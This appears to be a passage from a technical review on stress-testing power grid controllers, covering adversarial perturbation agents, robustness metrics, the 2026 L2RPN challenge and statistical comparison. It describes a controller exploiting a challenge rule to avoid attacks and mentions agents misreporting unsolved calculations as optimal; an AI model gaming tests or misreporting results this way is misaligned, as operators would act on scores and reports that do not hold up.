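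On simulated networks of 13, 123 and 8,500 nodes, this controller had no voltage violations in 8,295 half-hourly test cases. The same learning method without the ranges left between 2.3% and 7.6% of voltages outside the limits. The added caution raised average power losses by 8%, 4% and 12% on the three networks. On the largest network, the cautious controller lost 73% more power than another learned controller, which left 8.4% of voltages outside the limits.

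A conventional optimisation also avoided all violations. It had lower losses than the cautious controller on the smallest network and higher losses on the other two. The learned controller's main advantage was speed. On the largest network, it took 66 milliseconds per decision, while the optimisation took more than half an hour.

The absence of violations depends on an accurate model of the network. On the 13-node network, the highest voltage was 1.0484 per unit, 0.0016 below the limit. Errors in the line data could easily push the voltage over the limit, and the test did not include any.

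Better estimates of demand can improve a controller's performance without any change to the controller. In *Data-Assimilation-Assisted Reinforcement Learning for Power Grid Control under Load Uncertainty*, Hu, Bao and colleagues (2026) trained controllers, froze their policies and gave them demand estimates from a filter. The filter simulates many possible patterns of demand, compares them with new measurements and shifts its estimate towards the patterns that fit. This improved the controllers' rewards, especially when demand was more uncertain than in training. The filter assumes that engineers know roughly how demand changes and how noisy the meters are. The experiments used a simplified grid with 36 substations and the linear power flow approximation, so they did not test voltage problems.

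### Recognising an unfamiliar grid

An ensemble is a group of neural networks trained separately for the same task. If five networks predict loadings between 0.90 and 0.92 for a line, their agreement gives some reason to trust the prediction. If the predictions range from 0.84 to 1.02, the situation may be unlike those in the training data. In the study of the small grid with the unusual layout, results from separate training runs of the same model sometimes differed by more than the model's average error. Results within each run varied much less, so a single network could look consistent and still be wrong.

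Disagreement within an ensemble can reveal errors only if the networks make different mistakes. If all five networks were trained on a grid whose two parallel lines had equal reactances, they would all predict a 50/50 split, even if the real reactances differed. Training them on different versions of the grid would make their disagreement more informative, but only if at least one version were close to the real grid.

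Another method compares each new observation s with the training data. A common measure of distance is

d² = (s − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (s − μ)

where μ is the average training observation and Σ describes how much the inputs vary, separately and together. Readings of 60 and 40 megawatts may each be ordinary. But if the two lines never differed by more than about 1 megawatt in training, a difference of 20 gives a very large d. The controller can then ask for help or hand over to a simpler rule.

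This works only if the detector receives the meter readings. If it receives the state estimate of 50 and 50 megawatts instead, the observation resembles the training data. Setting the alarm threshold is also difficult, because a record day of solar output may fall outside the training data but be harmless to the grid.

### Retraining and tests on real equipment

Controllers without machine learning also depend on accurate models. *Wide-Area Feedback Control for Renewables-Heavy Power Systems* (2025) notes that engineers must recalibrate a conventional controller after a large change in the grid's properties. Recalibration is quick, though. On a 9-bus grid, setting up the conventional controller took 2.2 seconds, while training the learned one took 6.28 hours. A learned controller that needs complete retraining after every major change could spend a long time out of date.

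Tests on physical equipment can reveal errors that the simulator shares with the controller. Engineers can connect real devices to a simulated grid that responds in real time, which is called hardware-in-the-loop testing, or they can use a complete physical circuit in a laboratory. *Model-Free DRL Control for Power Inverters* (2026) reports a test of a learned controller on a physical circuit with a three-phase inverter, a programmable power supply and an electronic load. Based on simulations and this experiment together, the paper concludes that the controller handled sudden load changes and wrong component values better than two conventional methods. This is useful evidence for controlling one device, but a single inverter in a laboratory lacks the changing connections and interacting equipment of a grid.

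Studies of larger systems are often only partly linked to real operation. Hoppe and colleagues used a real grid layout but simulated its operation, and they leave field and hardware tests to future work. TenneT's GridOptions software works with a real grid, in an area with eight substations. According to de Jong and colleagues, simple switching strategies from the tool could reduce line congestion by 10 to 20%. The tool finds these strategies with conventional power flow calculations, so its results do not show how a learned controller would cope with errors in the grid model.

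## How is a stress test designed and scored?

A stress test runs a controller through a planned set of disturbed scenarios and scores it on measures fixed in advance. The designer decides which function to test, which scenarios to run, what to disturb and by how much, which undisturbed run to use as a baseline, what to measure, how many runs to make and what counts as a pass. Researchers have made these choices so differently that their results are hard to compare. For example, Chung and Zhang counted voltage violations over 50 days, while Pan and colleagues counted the steps until a blackout.

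Tjhay, Bessa and Paulos proposed a more general test in their 2025 paper on robustness and resilience. They intended it to assess finished controllers under the EU's AI Act and tried it on a learned controller that relieves overloaded lines on the 14-bus grid.

### The function under test

Tjhay and colleagues tested only the AI assistant that advises the dispatcher. A separate program alters the assistant's observation but not the simulated grid, so any loss of performance comes from how the assistant reacts to bad input. The test leaves out the state estimator, which would discard some of the altered values, and the dispatcher, who might reject a strange recommendation. It can therefore reveal a weakness that a complete control room would partly make up for.

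By contrast, a good result from testing a complete system can hide a weak component. *Generative Autonomous Grid Control* (2026) tested a neural network together with a safety layer that overrides dangerous actions. The combination prevented unsafe operation at every load level from 80% to 120% of normal. The override rate stayed near 1% at normal and high load but rose sharply at light load, so the neural network must have performed much worse there. A test that recorded only the final outcome would not have shown this. Xie recommends assessing the backup separately, for instance by measuring how often the switch to it succeeds and how long an override takes.

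Testing only part of a controller can also make a problem look worse than it is. For example, De Jong and colleagues' neural networks often chose different actions from the search program and still kept the grid running.

### The scenarios

Tjhay and colleagues used 35 scenarios on a 14-bus grid, each up to 8,064 steps long, or four weeks at five minutes per step. Long scenarios leave time for a bad decision to cause trouble hours later, and for the controller to recover. But the grid is small, so good results on it are weak evidence that a controller would work on a national grid.

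A set of mostly calm scenarios makes almost any controller look robust. If a controller stays idle while every line is below its warning level, a false reading during that time matters only if it crosses that level. Suppose at least one line exceeds its warning level in 5% of steps, and random faults occur in 2% of steps. If the two are unrelated, they coincide in 0.1% of steps, or about eight times in four weeks. To test more faults under stress, the designer can add more days with high demand or time the faults to hit the busiest hours. The average result then no longer describes ordinary operation, so it is better to report calm and stressed scenarios separately.

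Current tests also leave out many kinds of problems. *Engineering Trustworthy Agentic AI for Critical Systems* (Al-Refai, Shahbaz and colleagues, 2026) reviewed grid software in which a language model plans the work and calls engineering programs to do the calculations. Most evaluations used standard test grids or curated tasks, which do not fully cover corrupted measurements, outdated records of the grid's connections, cascading failures or the loss of the engineering programs. Such software differs from the switching controllers in L2RPN, but both depend on accurate data and a working simulator.

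### The disturbance and its budget

Tjhay and colleagues call a program that alters the controller's observation a perturbation agent, and they use three.

The random agent introduces missing and wrong values with a set probability.

The gradient agent uses the black-box method of Chen, Arnold and colleagues, which estimates gradients from the controller's responses. The agent may change values by up to 10%.

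The third agent is an attacker trained by reinforcement learning. It tries falsifications and learns which ones most reduce the controller's performance. The 10% limit does not apply to it, and it may also set values to zero or to very large numbers.

This difference in budget matters a great deal for a controller with a warning level. Suppose the controller acts when it reads a loading above 0.95. An attacker who can lower the reading by 10% hides an overload only if

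0.9 × true loading < 0.95

which means a true loading below about 1.056. A line at 1.08 would still appear to be at 0.972, and the controller would act. An attacker who can set the reading to zero can hide any overload. A warning level also makes gradients hard to estimate. If the true loading is 0.80, small changes in either direction leave the controller idle, so the estimated gradient is zero and the attacker does not learn which way to push.

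A budget in percent has odd effects of its own. Ten percent of a 500-megawatt reading is 50 megawatts, while 10% of zero is nothing, so the attacker cannot make a disconnected line appear to carry power. *RobustRLlib* (2026), a general software library for testing reinforcement learning, offers an alternative that scales the noise to each input's usual variation:

σᵢ = c · σ̂ᵢ

where σ̂ᵢ is the normal spread of input i, and c sets the strength of the noise for all inputs. A reading that normally varies by 20 megawatts then receives ten times as much noise as one that varies by 2.

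The budget also includes how long a fault lasts. If a simulated meter has an independent 20% chance of failing at each five-minute step, the chance that it fails for the whole of a given hour is 0.2¹², or about four in a billion. A real meter can stay broken until someone repairs it, so *RobustRLlib* can hold a sensor error constant for a whole run. It can also delay commands and observations or change the physical properties of the simulated system.

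Controllers can also exploit the rules that govern a disturbance. In the L2RPN challenge of 2026, the opponent in each region cancels a planned attack if any line on its list is already out of service. Krame Kadurha and colleagues therefore programmed their controller to keep one such line disconnected in each region when the grid can spare it. They state that this works only because of the rule. A storm can disconnect a line even when another is already out of service, so surviving a scenario this way is no evidence that a controller can handle the sudden loss of a line.

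### The undisturbed comparison run

To measure the effect of a disturbance, the designer runs the same scenario with and without it. Demand, generation, planned outages and the seed of the random number generator should be the same in both runs. Krame Kadurha and colleagues compared versions of their controller in a similar way, running each on the same 764 scenarios with the same seeds.

Matching also makes the result more precise. Suppose total reward varies between scenarios with a standard deviation of 20, both with and without the disturbance, and the two rewards have a correlation of 0.9. The difference within a matched pair then has a standard deviation of

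√(20² + 20² − 2 × 0.9 × 20 × 20) ≈ 8.9

If the scenarios are unrelated, the last term is zero and the figure is 28.3, so the designer would need ten times as many runs for the same precision.

Comparing decisions requires more care because, after the first wrong action, the disturbed and undisturbed grids are in different states, and the controller may rightly choose different actions in them. For a fair comparison, the tester gives the controller the true and false observations of the same grid at the same moment, separately, and carries out only the action it chooses from the false one.

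Comparing a controller's performance with and without a disturbance shows how much it drops, but not whether another controller would have done better. The designer therefore also needs to test a second controller under the same disturbance, and a poor choice can make the first look better than it is. *Communication-aware Wide-Area Damping Control using Risk-Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2025) compares a learned controller, which damps power swings between distant parts of a grid, with a conventional one that corrects for communication delays. The conventional controller's performance depended critically on how accurately it estimated the delay, so with a bad enough estimate, almost any controller would compare well with it.

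### Measures of robustness and recovery

Tjhay and colleagues measure lost reward, changed decisions, the similarity of actions, steps survived, reward per action, the inputs where the controller is weakest, and how long it takes to degrade and recover. In the simplified formulas for these measures below, rₜ is the reward at step t without the disturbance, r̃ₜ is the reward with it, and T is the number of steps in the undisturbed run.

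Lost reward is the missing share of the normal total:

L = Σ (rₜ − r̃ₜ) / Σ rₜ

This works when rewards are positive. When all rewards are penalties, as with Chung and Zhang's controller, the plain difference is easier to interpret.

The share of changed decisions is

C = (number of false observations that change the action) / K

where K is the number of false observations. Since a small change in an action may not matter, similarity compares the elementary moves that make up each action, such as switching one line or moving one generator to another busbar. If A is the set of moves that the controller would choose from the true observation, and Ã the set it chooses from the false one, their similarity is

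S = |A ∩ Ã| / |A ∪ Ã|

S is the number of moves the two actions share, divided by the number of distinct moves across both. If neither action contains any moves, S is 1.

Survival is T̃ / T, where T̃ is the number of steps before the disturbed run ends. Reward per action is Σ r̃ₜ / N, where N counts the actions taken, here without idle steps. The weakness of input i is

vᵢ = (falsifications of i that came with a changed decision) / (all falsifications of i)

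If performance is last normal at step t₀, lowest at t₁ and normal again at t₂, the degradation time is t₁ − t₀ and the recovery time is t₂ − t₁.

In an invented scenario of ten steps, the attacker falsifies the observations at steps 3, 4 and 5:

| Step | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward without attack | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 100 |
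| Reward with attack | 10 | 10 | 6 | 2 | 4 | 5 | 8 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 75 |

The lost reward is 25%, and survival is 100%. Performance is last normal at step 2, lowest at step 4 and normal again at step 8, so the degradation time is two steps (10 minutes) and the recovery time is four steps (20 minutes).

At step 3, the true observation would lead the controller to move a generator and line B to the second busbar, but the false one makes it stay idle. The two actions share no moves, so their similarity is 0. At step 4, the controller moves the generator and line C instead of the generator and line B. The two actions share one of three distinct moves, so their similarity is 1/3. At step 5, the controller stays idle with either observation, so the similarity is 1. The average similarity is 0.44. Two of the three false observations changed the decision, so C is 67%. Dividing by all ten steps instead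 would make the same run look much better, at 20%.

If the controller takes two actions in the undisturbed run and three in the disturbed one, its reward per action falls from 50 to 25. The controller probably needed the extra action to repair the damage.

An input's weakness is the share of its falsifications that came with a changed decision. Suppose the attacker falsified the loading of line A and a generator's output at step 3, the loading of line A and a customer's demand at step 4, and the generator's output and the customer's demand at step 5. If the controller's decision changed at steps 3 and 4 but not at step 5, the loading of line A has a weakness of 1 and the other two inputs each have a weakness of 0.5. Two falsifications per input are too few to be sure, and the attacker changed two inputs at each step, so the designer should next falsify the loading of line A alone.

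### Scores that hide failures

Some of these measures can mislead when a run ends early. Suppose the grid in the example had blacked out after step 4. The total reward would be 28, and survival 40%. The controller would have lost 12 points over the four completed steps, or 3 per step. That is close to the 2.5 per step in the run where it recovered, because the average leaves out everything after the blackout. Counting the six missing steps as zero reward raises the loss to 7.2 per step. The blackout run also has no recovery time, and excluding it from the average recovery time would make recovery look quicker and more reliable than it was.

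Median survival time can hide failures too, because it equals the full length of the test whenever more than half of the scenarios run to the end. *Interpretable Policy Distillation for Power Grid Topology Control* (2026) trained simpler programs to copy a neural network and tested them on 100 scenarios held back from training. Their median survival was 6,048 steps, the full three weeks, although only 59 scenarios ran to the end. The mean was about 4,728 steps, which implies that the other 41 lasted less than ten days on average. The copies still did better than the original network, which completed only 37.

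The same study found that a controller can earn a high total reward despite temporary overloads. Grid2Op allows these for a few steps, so the score may barely reflect how little safety margin the controller has. *LLMs and Agentic AI Systems for Smart Grids* (2026), a tutorial on grid software built around language models, recommends reporting the worst violation as well as the share of runs that stay within all limits. It also advises reporting the worst value when every run passes, to show how close the runs came to a limit.

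### The number of runs

The 35 scenarios of Tjhay and colleagues contain up to 282,240 steps, but these are far from independent. Neighbouring steps have similar weather and demand, and a single blackout removes the rest of a scenario. The precision of average survival therefore depends mainly on the number of scenarios, n, through the standard error

s / √n

where s is the standard deviation between scenarios. If s were 30 percentage points, 35 scenarios would give a standard error of about 5 points, and the true average could easily be 10 points higher or lower than the measured one. Such a test can detect a collapse in performance, but it cannot separate a controller with 95% survival from one with 90%. Finding rare failures takes many more runs.

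Repeating each scenario shows how consistently a controller succeeds, since random faults hit different readings each time and some controllers choose their actions partly at random. *LLMs and Agentic AI Systems for Smart Grids* describes a measure called pass^k, the share of scenarios in which all k repeated runs succeed. Suppose 95% of single runs succeed. If every run in every scenario has the same independent 5% chance of failing, the expected pass^8 is 0.95⁸, or about 66%. If instead the same 5% of scenarios always fail, pass^8 remains 95%, and engineers can look for the cause in those scenarios.

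### Three attackers, three verdicts

The controller that Tjhay and colleagues tested had a survival of about 95% under random faults with a probability of 20%. The gradient agent did little harm, but the learned attacker cut reward, survival and reward per action to less than 30% of their normal values.

An operator who had tested only against the first two would have concluded that the controller was robust. But the result does not prove that learned attackers search better than gradient attackers, because the learned one also had more freedom to change values. Two more experiments would separate these explanations. One would limit the learned attacker to changes of 10%, and the other would set values to zero or to very large numbers at random. If the random extreme values did nearly as much damage, the controller's main problem would be accepting impossible readings, and a simple range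 check might fix much of it. If the learned attacker still succeeded within 10%, the weakness would be harder to repair.

Extreme values are a fair test of a controller that takes raw data, because failed meters do produce zeros. They are less realistic when the controller gets its data from a state estimator, because a learned attacker that ignores the estimator's consistency check may rely on false data that would never reach the controller.

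Reward per action fell as well as survival, so the controller must have done worse even before the runs ended, either by taking more actions or by getting less reward from each. A blackout that only cut a normal run short would reduce the total reward and the number of actions together, so their ratio would hardly change.

The 95% survival under random faults is also ambiguous. In a four-week scenario, it could mean that every run ended 1.4 days early, or that one run in 20 failed immediately and the others finished. The second case might involve one dangerous combination of missing readings that engineers could find and fix. Publishing the result of each scenario would show how the failures were distributed.

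The AI4REALNET project has since built a larger evaluation framework. According to CORDIS's *AI for REAL-world NETwork operation*, it has 62 performance indicators and 12 scenarios for electricity, railways and air traffic control, with separate perturbation agents for each field. It measures resilience by recovery after a disturbance and also covers human operators' trust and workload. This describes a controller's behavior more fully, but the robustness result still depends on how strong the perturbation agents are.

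### Outages, delays and solver failures

Some stress tests vary the condition of the equipment instead of the size of false readings. *Robustness Evaluation of Machine Learning Models for Fault Classification and Localization* (2025) tests programs that identify the type and location of a fault on a power line. It removes sensors, lowers the rate at which they take readings and interrupts communication. Varying one condition at a time makes it easy to find the cause of an error, but a storm may cause all three problems at once. If each problem has three levels of severity, there are nine settings with a single problem and 63 with one or more. A designer who can't run all 63 can test the nine and then the combinations that a storm or a failed data centre would plausibly cause.

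The delays in a stress test should match how quickly the controller acts. *Communication-aware Wide-Area Damping Control using Risk-Constrained Reinforcement Learning* includes tests with delays of up to a tenth of a second, which matter because its controller responds to fast power swings. Such delays would make no difference to a switching controller that acts every five minutes, which needs tests with readings that are several minutes old. For each delay setting, the study shows the scenario with the largest frequency deviation. This is sensible because a brief peak can trip equipment even when the average deviation is small. However, the worst result tends to grow with the number of scenarios, so this measure can be used to compare two controllers only if they are tested on the same scenarios.

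The simulator's power flow solver starts from a guess at the voltages and improves it step by step, but sometimes it never reaches a solution. This can mean that the grid has no stable operating state, as in a voltage collapse, or that the numerical method failed on a grid that would have survived. The test designer has to decide in advance how to score such cases.

*Generative Autonomous Grid Control* shows how much a success rate can depend on how unsolved cases are counted. Its N-1 test disconnected the 20 most heavily loaded lines and the 20 largest generators, one at a time. The solver found a solution for all 20 generator outages but only one line outage, so the evidence on line outages comes from a single case. The frequency stayed at 60 hertz in every solved case. The paper attributes the 19 missing results to the solver, not the controller, but it also describes those cases as heading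 for voltage collapse, which would be a real failure. The success rate is 21 out of 21 if the unsolved cases are left out, and 21 out of 40, or 52.5%, if they all count as failures.

L2RPN takes the strict approach. According to Krame Kadurha and colleagues, a scenario ends when the solver finds no solution or the generators cannot carry out the changes in output, and the early end lowers the controller's score. This may sometimes penalize a controller for a numerical problem, but it means a controller gains nothing by steering the grid into states the solver cannot handle.

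When one solver fails on a case, another may still find a solution. *Benchmarking CPU, GPU, and ML Power-Flow Solvers from 14 to 70,000 Buses* (2026) keeps unsolved cases in its results, reports how often each solver succeeds, and uses a separate program to check whether the currents at each bus balance. A solution that passes this check shows that the grid had a possible operating state, even if another solver failed to find it. Software that reports on its own calculations should also be tested for whether it reports them correctly. According to *LLMs and Agentic AI Systems for Smart Grids*, the worst error is to report an unsolved case as an optimal solution, because an operator might act on it.

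### Setting the pass mark

Tjhay and colleagues' measures describe how a controller responds to a disturbance, but they don't include a pass mark. Xie finds that no universally accepted certification framework exists for AI in grid operation, so for now a designer has to decide whether, for example, 95% survival is enough, and defend that choice.

A score based only on the loss of performance can favour a bad controller. Suppose a controller passes if it keeps at least 90% of its normal reward under attack. A controller that falls from 100 to 88 fails, while one that falls from 50 to 49 passes, although the first is still far better under attack. Adding a minimum reward under attack, say 80, would exclude the second controller too. A sensible minimum is at least the reward that a simple alternative, such as doing nothing or using a conventional controller, would get under the same disturbance.

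Combined scores allow a strength in one area to make up for a weakness in another. Krame Kadurha and colleagues give the formula for the 2026 challenge as

0.8 × operation score + 0.2 × low-carbon score

where the operation score falls with losses, blackouts and the cost of adjusting generation, and the low-carbon score rises with the share of available renewable energy used. A controller with scores of 75 and 30 gets 66 points, as does one with scores of 60 and 90. This may be reasonable for a competition, but an operator would probably not accept more blackouts in exchange for more solar power. Requirements that allow no such trade, such as keeping every customer connected, need pass marks of their own.

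Weighting failures by their consequences avoids treating a brief overload like a blackout. Xie describes a measure called risk exposure, the expected loss from all possible failures f:

RE = Σ P(f) · S(f)

where P(f) is the probability of a failure and S(f) its severity. A failure that occurs in one scenario in 100 and leaves 10 megawatt-hours of demand unserved contributes 0.1. One that occurs in one scenario in 10,000 but costs 5,000 megawatt-hours contributes 0.5, so it matters five times as much. The difficulty is P(f). Stress tests contain far more trouble than ordinary operation, so the failure rates they produce are not real-world probabilities, and nobody knows how likely a particular attack is. For attacks, it is more practical to limit the damage if the attack happens.

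The pass mark can also differ between disturbances. Missing readings are routine, so an operator could reasonably expect a controller to perform almost normally when a few are absent. When an attacker can replace any value with any other, good switching decisions may be impossible, and a fair test requires the system to recognise the problem and hand control to a person or a simpler rule. Total reward suits this case less well than the measures Al-Refai and colleagues recommend, which include the rate of unsafe actions, the severity of violations and how well human override works.

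Setting the pass marks before the test prevents the designer from choosing a flattering measure afterwards. The strictness of each mark also matters when there are many measures. If a sound controller had a 5% chance of missing each of 62 marks through bad luck, it would miss about three on average. Requiring a pass on all 62 would then reject most sound controllers, unless the results were strongly correlated.

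Because the result depends so much on the attacker's strength, a pass or fail at one budget is less useful than a series of tests. The designer can allow changes of 2%, 5%, 10% and 20%, then report the largest budget at which the controller still meets every criterion. If it passes at 10% and fails at 20%, the operator knows roughly how much falsification the other safeguards must block.

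## Do stress-test results hold up when repeated or when the attacker changes?

A controller that passes a stress test may fail when engineers retrain it, run it on new scenarios or change the attacker's rules. The 2026 L2RPN challenge, part of the AI4REALNET project, produced an unusually well-documented example. Krame Kadurha and colleagues published the code of their entry, compared versions of it on the same hundreds of scenarios, and described how it exploits a rule in the test.

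### A controller that searches instead of learning

The challenge grid has 118 buses, 186 lines and 62 generators. Each scenario lasts one week, and an opponent can cut any of 22 lines, divided among three regions. The entry completed 189 of the 208 scenarios in the final test, or 91%.

While every line is at or below 90% of its limit, the controller mainly returns generators to their cheapest settings. If a simulation shows that doing nothing would push a line to 130% of its limit, the controller collects possible actions. Some come from a library of 907 busbar arrangements that relieved overloads in earlier simulations. Others come from a formula that estimates how flows shift when a line opens, and from an optimisation program that adjusts generators, batteries and renewable output.

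The controller then simulates each candidate for ten minutes with the full alternating-current equations and calculates a penalty. Overloads raise the penalty steeply, especially on lines that are about to disconnect, while wasted renewable energy and changes in generation add less. The controller picks the candidate with the lowest penalty and may combine it with actions in other regions. Some dangers take longer than ten minutes to appear, so separate routines prepare for maintenance outages up to an hour ahead and look for slow overloads over 40 minutes. In the challenge, 99% of decisions took less than 0.77 seconds.

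Krame Kadurha and colleagues also tried machine learning in three places. A program that learned to suggest extra candidates did not detectably improve the score. The best learned method for ranking candidates only matched the hand-written one, and a policy that chose actions directly did worse after training than before. They also trained models to predict whether the grid would survive for 40 to 200 steps after an outage. Given one action that led to survival and one that did not, these models ranked them correctly only 57 to 61% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

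They limit this finding to the models and data they tested, and an AlphaZero controller did win in 2022. But anyone proposing a learned controller for this grid should now compare it with a program that does not learn.

### How an open line stops the attacks

The controller relies on the rule that a region's opponent cancels a planned attack if any line on its list is already out of service. Attacks in each region follow a hidden schedule, with one about every 32 hours.

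A cancelled attack does not reset the timer, so the opponent loses another scheduled attack every five minutes until none are left. If a line stays open for half an hour after the first attack is due, the opponent can lose all of its attacks in that region for the week.

Krame Kadurha and colleagues chose one line in each region to keep disconnected, based on which losses would strain the rest of the grid least. The controller disconnects these lines whenever it forecasts a maximum loading of 95% or less, without first simulating the consequences. It also does not reconnect a region's only disconnected line unless some line on the grid exceeds its limit.

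To measure the effect, they ran versions with and without line opening on the same 764 scenarios. They also tested two simple programs for comparison.

| Controller | Attacks carried out | Scenarios completed |
|---|---|---|
| Full controller | 62 | 706 |
| Without opening lines in advance | 2,378 | 679 |
| Doing nothing | 1,226 | 152 |
| Only reconnecting lines | 3,513 | 92 |

### Avoiding attacks and withstanding them

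Opening lines in advance prevented about 97% of the attacks. Only 62 attacks remained, so at least 702 of the 764 runs had none. The full controller's 92% completion rate therefore mainly shows how it performs when the grid is not attacked. Krame Kadurha and colleagues say that the attack counts measure exposure, not how well the controller withstands an attack.

The version that did not open lines in advance provides better evidence that the controller can cope with most of these attacks, which cut a single line for about two hours. That version faced about three attacks per run and still completed 89% of the scenarios.

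Even this version did not face the full schedule, which could include about 16 attacks a week across the three regions. This is probably because it still refused to reconnect a region's only open line. After the first attack in a region, the line that the opponent had cut stayed open and blocked later attacks there, which would explain the average of about one attack per region. By contrast, the program that only reconnects lines exposed a region to another attack each time it restored a line, and it completed fewer scenarios than doing nothing did.

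Although the full controller faced 2,316 fewer attacks, it completed only 27 more scenarios. Part of the reason may be that an open line weakens the grid. If three identical lines, each with a limit of 100 megawatts, share 150 megawatts, an attacker who cuts one leaves 75 on each of the others. But if the controller keeps one of the three open and a storm disconnects another, the last line has to carry all 150.

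Krame Kadurha and colleagues warn that an attacker who can target another line could exploit this lost redundancy. They propose testing against attackers who adapt their timing and targets to cause as much damage as possible. Their own tests covered only one grid and one set of attack rules. A simple next experiment would let the attacker cut any line on its list that is still in service, then compare both versions again. If the version with open lines did worse, a tactic that earned points in the challenge would be a liability on a real grid.

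### Comparing two versions on the same scenarios

A simulator generates its random events from a starting number called a seed, so reusing a seed repeats the events. In these 764 pairs of runs, the seeds fixed the schedule of attacks but not which attacks took place, because that depended on the lines the controller had left open. The two versions therefore faced very different amounts of disruption even with identical seeds.

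Both versions completed 646 scenarios and both failed in 25. These 671 scenarios do not help to decide which version is better. Of the other 93, the full controller alone completed 60, and the version without opened lines alone completed 33. If opening lines made no difference, each of the 93 would be equally likely to go either way, like a coin toss. The McNemar test calculates the chance of a split at least this uneven:

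p = 2 · Σ C(93, k) / 2⁹³ ≈ 0.007

where k runs from 60 to 93 and C(93, k) is the number of ways to choose k scenarios out of 93. Chance alone would produce such a split in about one study out of 140.

Comparing two controllers scenario by scenario can detect a difference that comparing their totals would miss. The full controller completed 706 scenarios, and a reduced version without the routine that prepares for maintenance outages completed 689. A test that treated these as unrelated sets of runs would give a p-value of about 0.12, which is weak evidence of a difference. But the full controller completed 23 scenarios that the reduced one did not, while the reduced one completed 6 that the full one did not, so the paired test gives a p-value of 0.002.

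Krame Kadurha and colleagues removed nine components in turn, and six of them made a difference at the usual 5% level. If no component had any effect, nine tests would still produce 0.45 false alarms on average. One way to allow for this is to divide the threshold by the number of tests, which lowers it to 0.0056. The two optimisation programs and the preparation for maintenance outages still pass, while opening lines in advance narrowly misses, with a p-value of 0.007. The effect on the number of attacks is clear, but the gain in completed scenarios is less certain.

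### From validation to the final test

During the challenge's validation phase, Krame Kadurha and colleagues ran 33 evaluations of 14 versions on the same 208 scenarios and used the results to decide which components to keep. When scores are noisy, the best of many is likely to be partly due to luck. If 14 equally good versions had independent random errors with a standard deviation of 2 points, the best score would be about 3.4 points too high on average. Selecting versions this way is a form of overfitting, in which a program comes to suit the test scenarios better than new ones.

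The entry's score fell from 72.93 in validation to 64.39 on the final scenarios, which nobody had used for tuning. Overfitting could explain the drop, but the number of completed scenarios rose from 184 to 189. Krame Kadurha and colleagues have not found the cause. The remaining failures may have come earlier in the week, which loses more points, or operating costs may have been higher. Comparing the other entries' scores in both phases would help, because a similar drop for all of them would suggest that the scenarios caused it, not this controller.

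A smaller comparison had already misled the controller. In a retraining step, it tested a different set of three lines to keep open and adopted that set because it did 16.5 points better than the original on ten scenarios. On the 208 validation scenarios, the gain was only 0.78 points, well within the noise. When the controller repeated the ten-scenario test in the final phase, the new set did 4.2 points worse, and the controller kept the original lines.

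The rule for accepting a new set requires an average lead greater than

1.96 · σ / √N

where σ is the standard deviation of the differences in score and N is the number of scenarios. The factor 1.96 is right for large samples, while ten scenarios call for about 2.26. The controller also tests as many scenarios as it can within an hour, so a faster computer might have reached a different decision.

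The code also behaved differently on the challenge platform. In the local runs, the controller recalculated how power would shift between lines after every change in the grid's connections, but on the platform a programming problem kept these figures at their values from the start of the scenario. Simulating each candidate would have caught many poor suggestions, but the 764 local runs still used a slightly different program from the one that earned the official scores.

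Published code makes such problems easier to find. The repository contains the settings and results of every local run and the script that produces the comparison. Other researchers could use these records to count how many of the runs with an attack ended in a blackout, which would be a better measure of how well the controller withstands attacks than the overall completion rate.

Competitions have long used hidden scenarios to guard against overfitting. *Learning to run a power network challenge for training topology controllers* (2019) describes how the first L2RPN contest ended with ten secret scenarios, and CodaLab's *L2RPN Delft 2023* (2023) states that the final submission would run only once on private data. Using 208 scenarios instead of ten makes an average score about 4.6 times as precise. But hidden scenarios cannot expose a controller that exploits the opponent's rules unless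 the organisers also change those rules for the final test.

Rankings sometimes stay the same when the test changes. *Learning to run a Power Network Challenge* (2021) reports that the same four teams took the first four places in the same order on both tracks of the late-2020 contests. This consistency partly reflects the teams themselves, which could tune an entry for each track, so it does not contradict Pan and colleagues' finding that a stronger attacker can reverse a ranking of fixed controllers.

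Heavy tuning also makes it harder to know how well a controller would work elsewhere. *Physics Informed Reinforcement Learning with Gibbs Priors for Topology Control* (2026) describes a strong program derived from the 2023 winner as highly specialised for its benchmark. Krame Kadurha and colleagues' controller is also specialised, storing 246 arrangements of one substation for the planned outage of one line. They say the same procedures could produce such records for another network, but they have not tried it.

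### Training the same controller again

Results can also vary because two reinforcement learning runs with identical settings can produce different controllers. Each run starts with random neural network parameters and tries random actions.

*GzDRL* (2026), which presents software for training simulated robots, reports that five training runs with the same random seed produced identical neural networks with a final reward of 18.43. With different seeds, the final reward averaged 18.08, with a standard deviation of 1.27, or about 7% of the average. Publishing the seed therefore lets others reproduce a result exactly, including any part of it that was due to a lucky or unlucky seed.

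Differences between repeated runs can be much larger. *Vision–Language Signals in Constrained RL* (2026) reports that rewards for simulated vehicles differed by up to 47% between paired repetitions of the same training. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes an analysis by Agarwal and colleagues of programs trained to play video games. When researchers judged a method by its average over five training runs, a change that added only random noise looked like an improvement in about half of the comparisons.

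Agarwal and colleagues recommend discarding the best and worst quarters of training runs before averaging. This makes comparisons between methods steadier, but it is a poor way to judge safety because an operator might install a controller from the worst quarter. The operator needs to know how bad those controllers are, and should test the specific one it plans to use.

More test scenarios cannot make up for too few training runs. If each of R controllers faces n different scenarios, the standard error of the average score is

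√(σₜ² / R + σₛ² / (R·n))

where σₜ is the standard deviation between training runs and σₛ the standard deviation between scenarios. With σₜ = 5 points and σₛ = 30, testing one controller on 900 scenarios gives a standard error of √(25 + 1), or 5.1 points. Testing ten controllers on 90 scenarios each takes the same number of simulations but gives √(2.5 + 1), or 1.9 points.

Training often takes too much computation to repeat many times. For *Centrally Coordinated Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Power Grid Topology Control* (2025), researchers planned ten training runs per controller on the 14-bus grid with an opponent, but finished only two for one type of controller because it needed so many simulations. Both runs did better than a simpler controller's average, but this would happen by chance about a quarter of the time if the two types were equally good.

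### Language-model agents that must show their calculations

Language-model agents carry out grid studies with engineering software. A planner or operator may act on their reports, although the agents do not switch lines themselves. *PowerAgentBench-SS* (Mylonas, Foti and colleagues, 2026) presents a test in which an agent gets credit for a conclusion only if it has run the calculation behind it.

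The agent has to find the 20 most dangerous double outages on a 39-bus grid. The grid's 46 lines and transformers form 1,035 possible pairs, and the agent may simulate only 80 of them. It can also call two tools that rank the pairs by rough estimates. A hidden program simulates all 1,035 pairs and compares the agent's list with the true worst 20.

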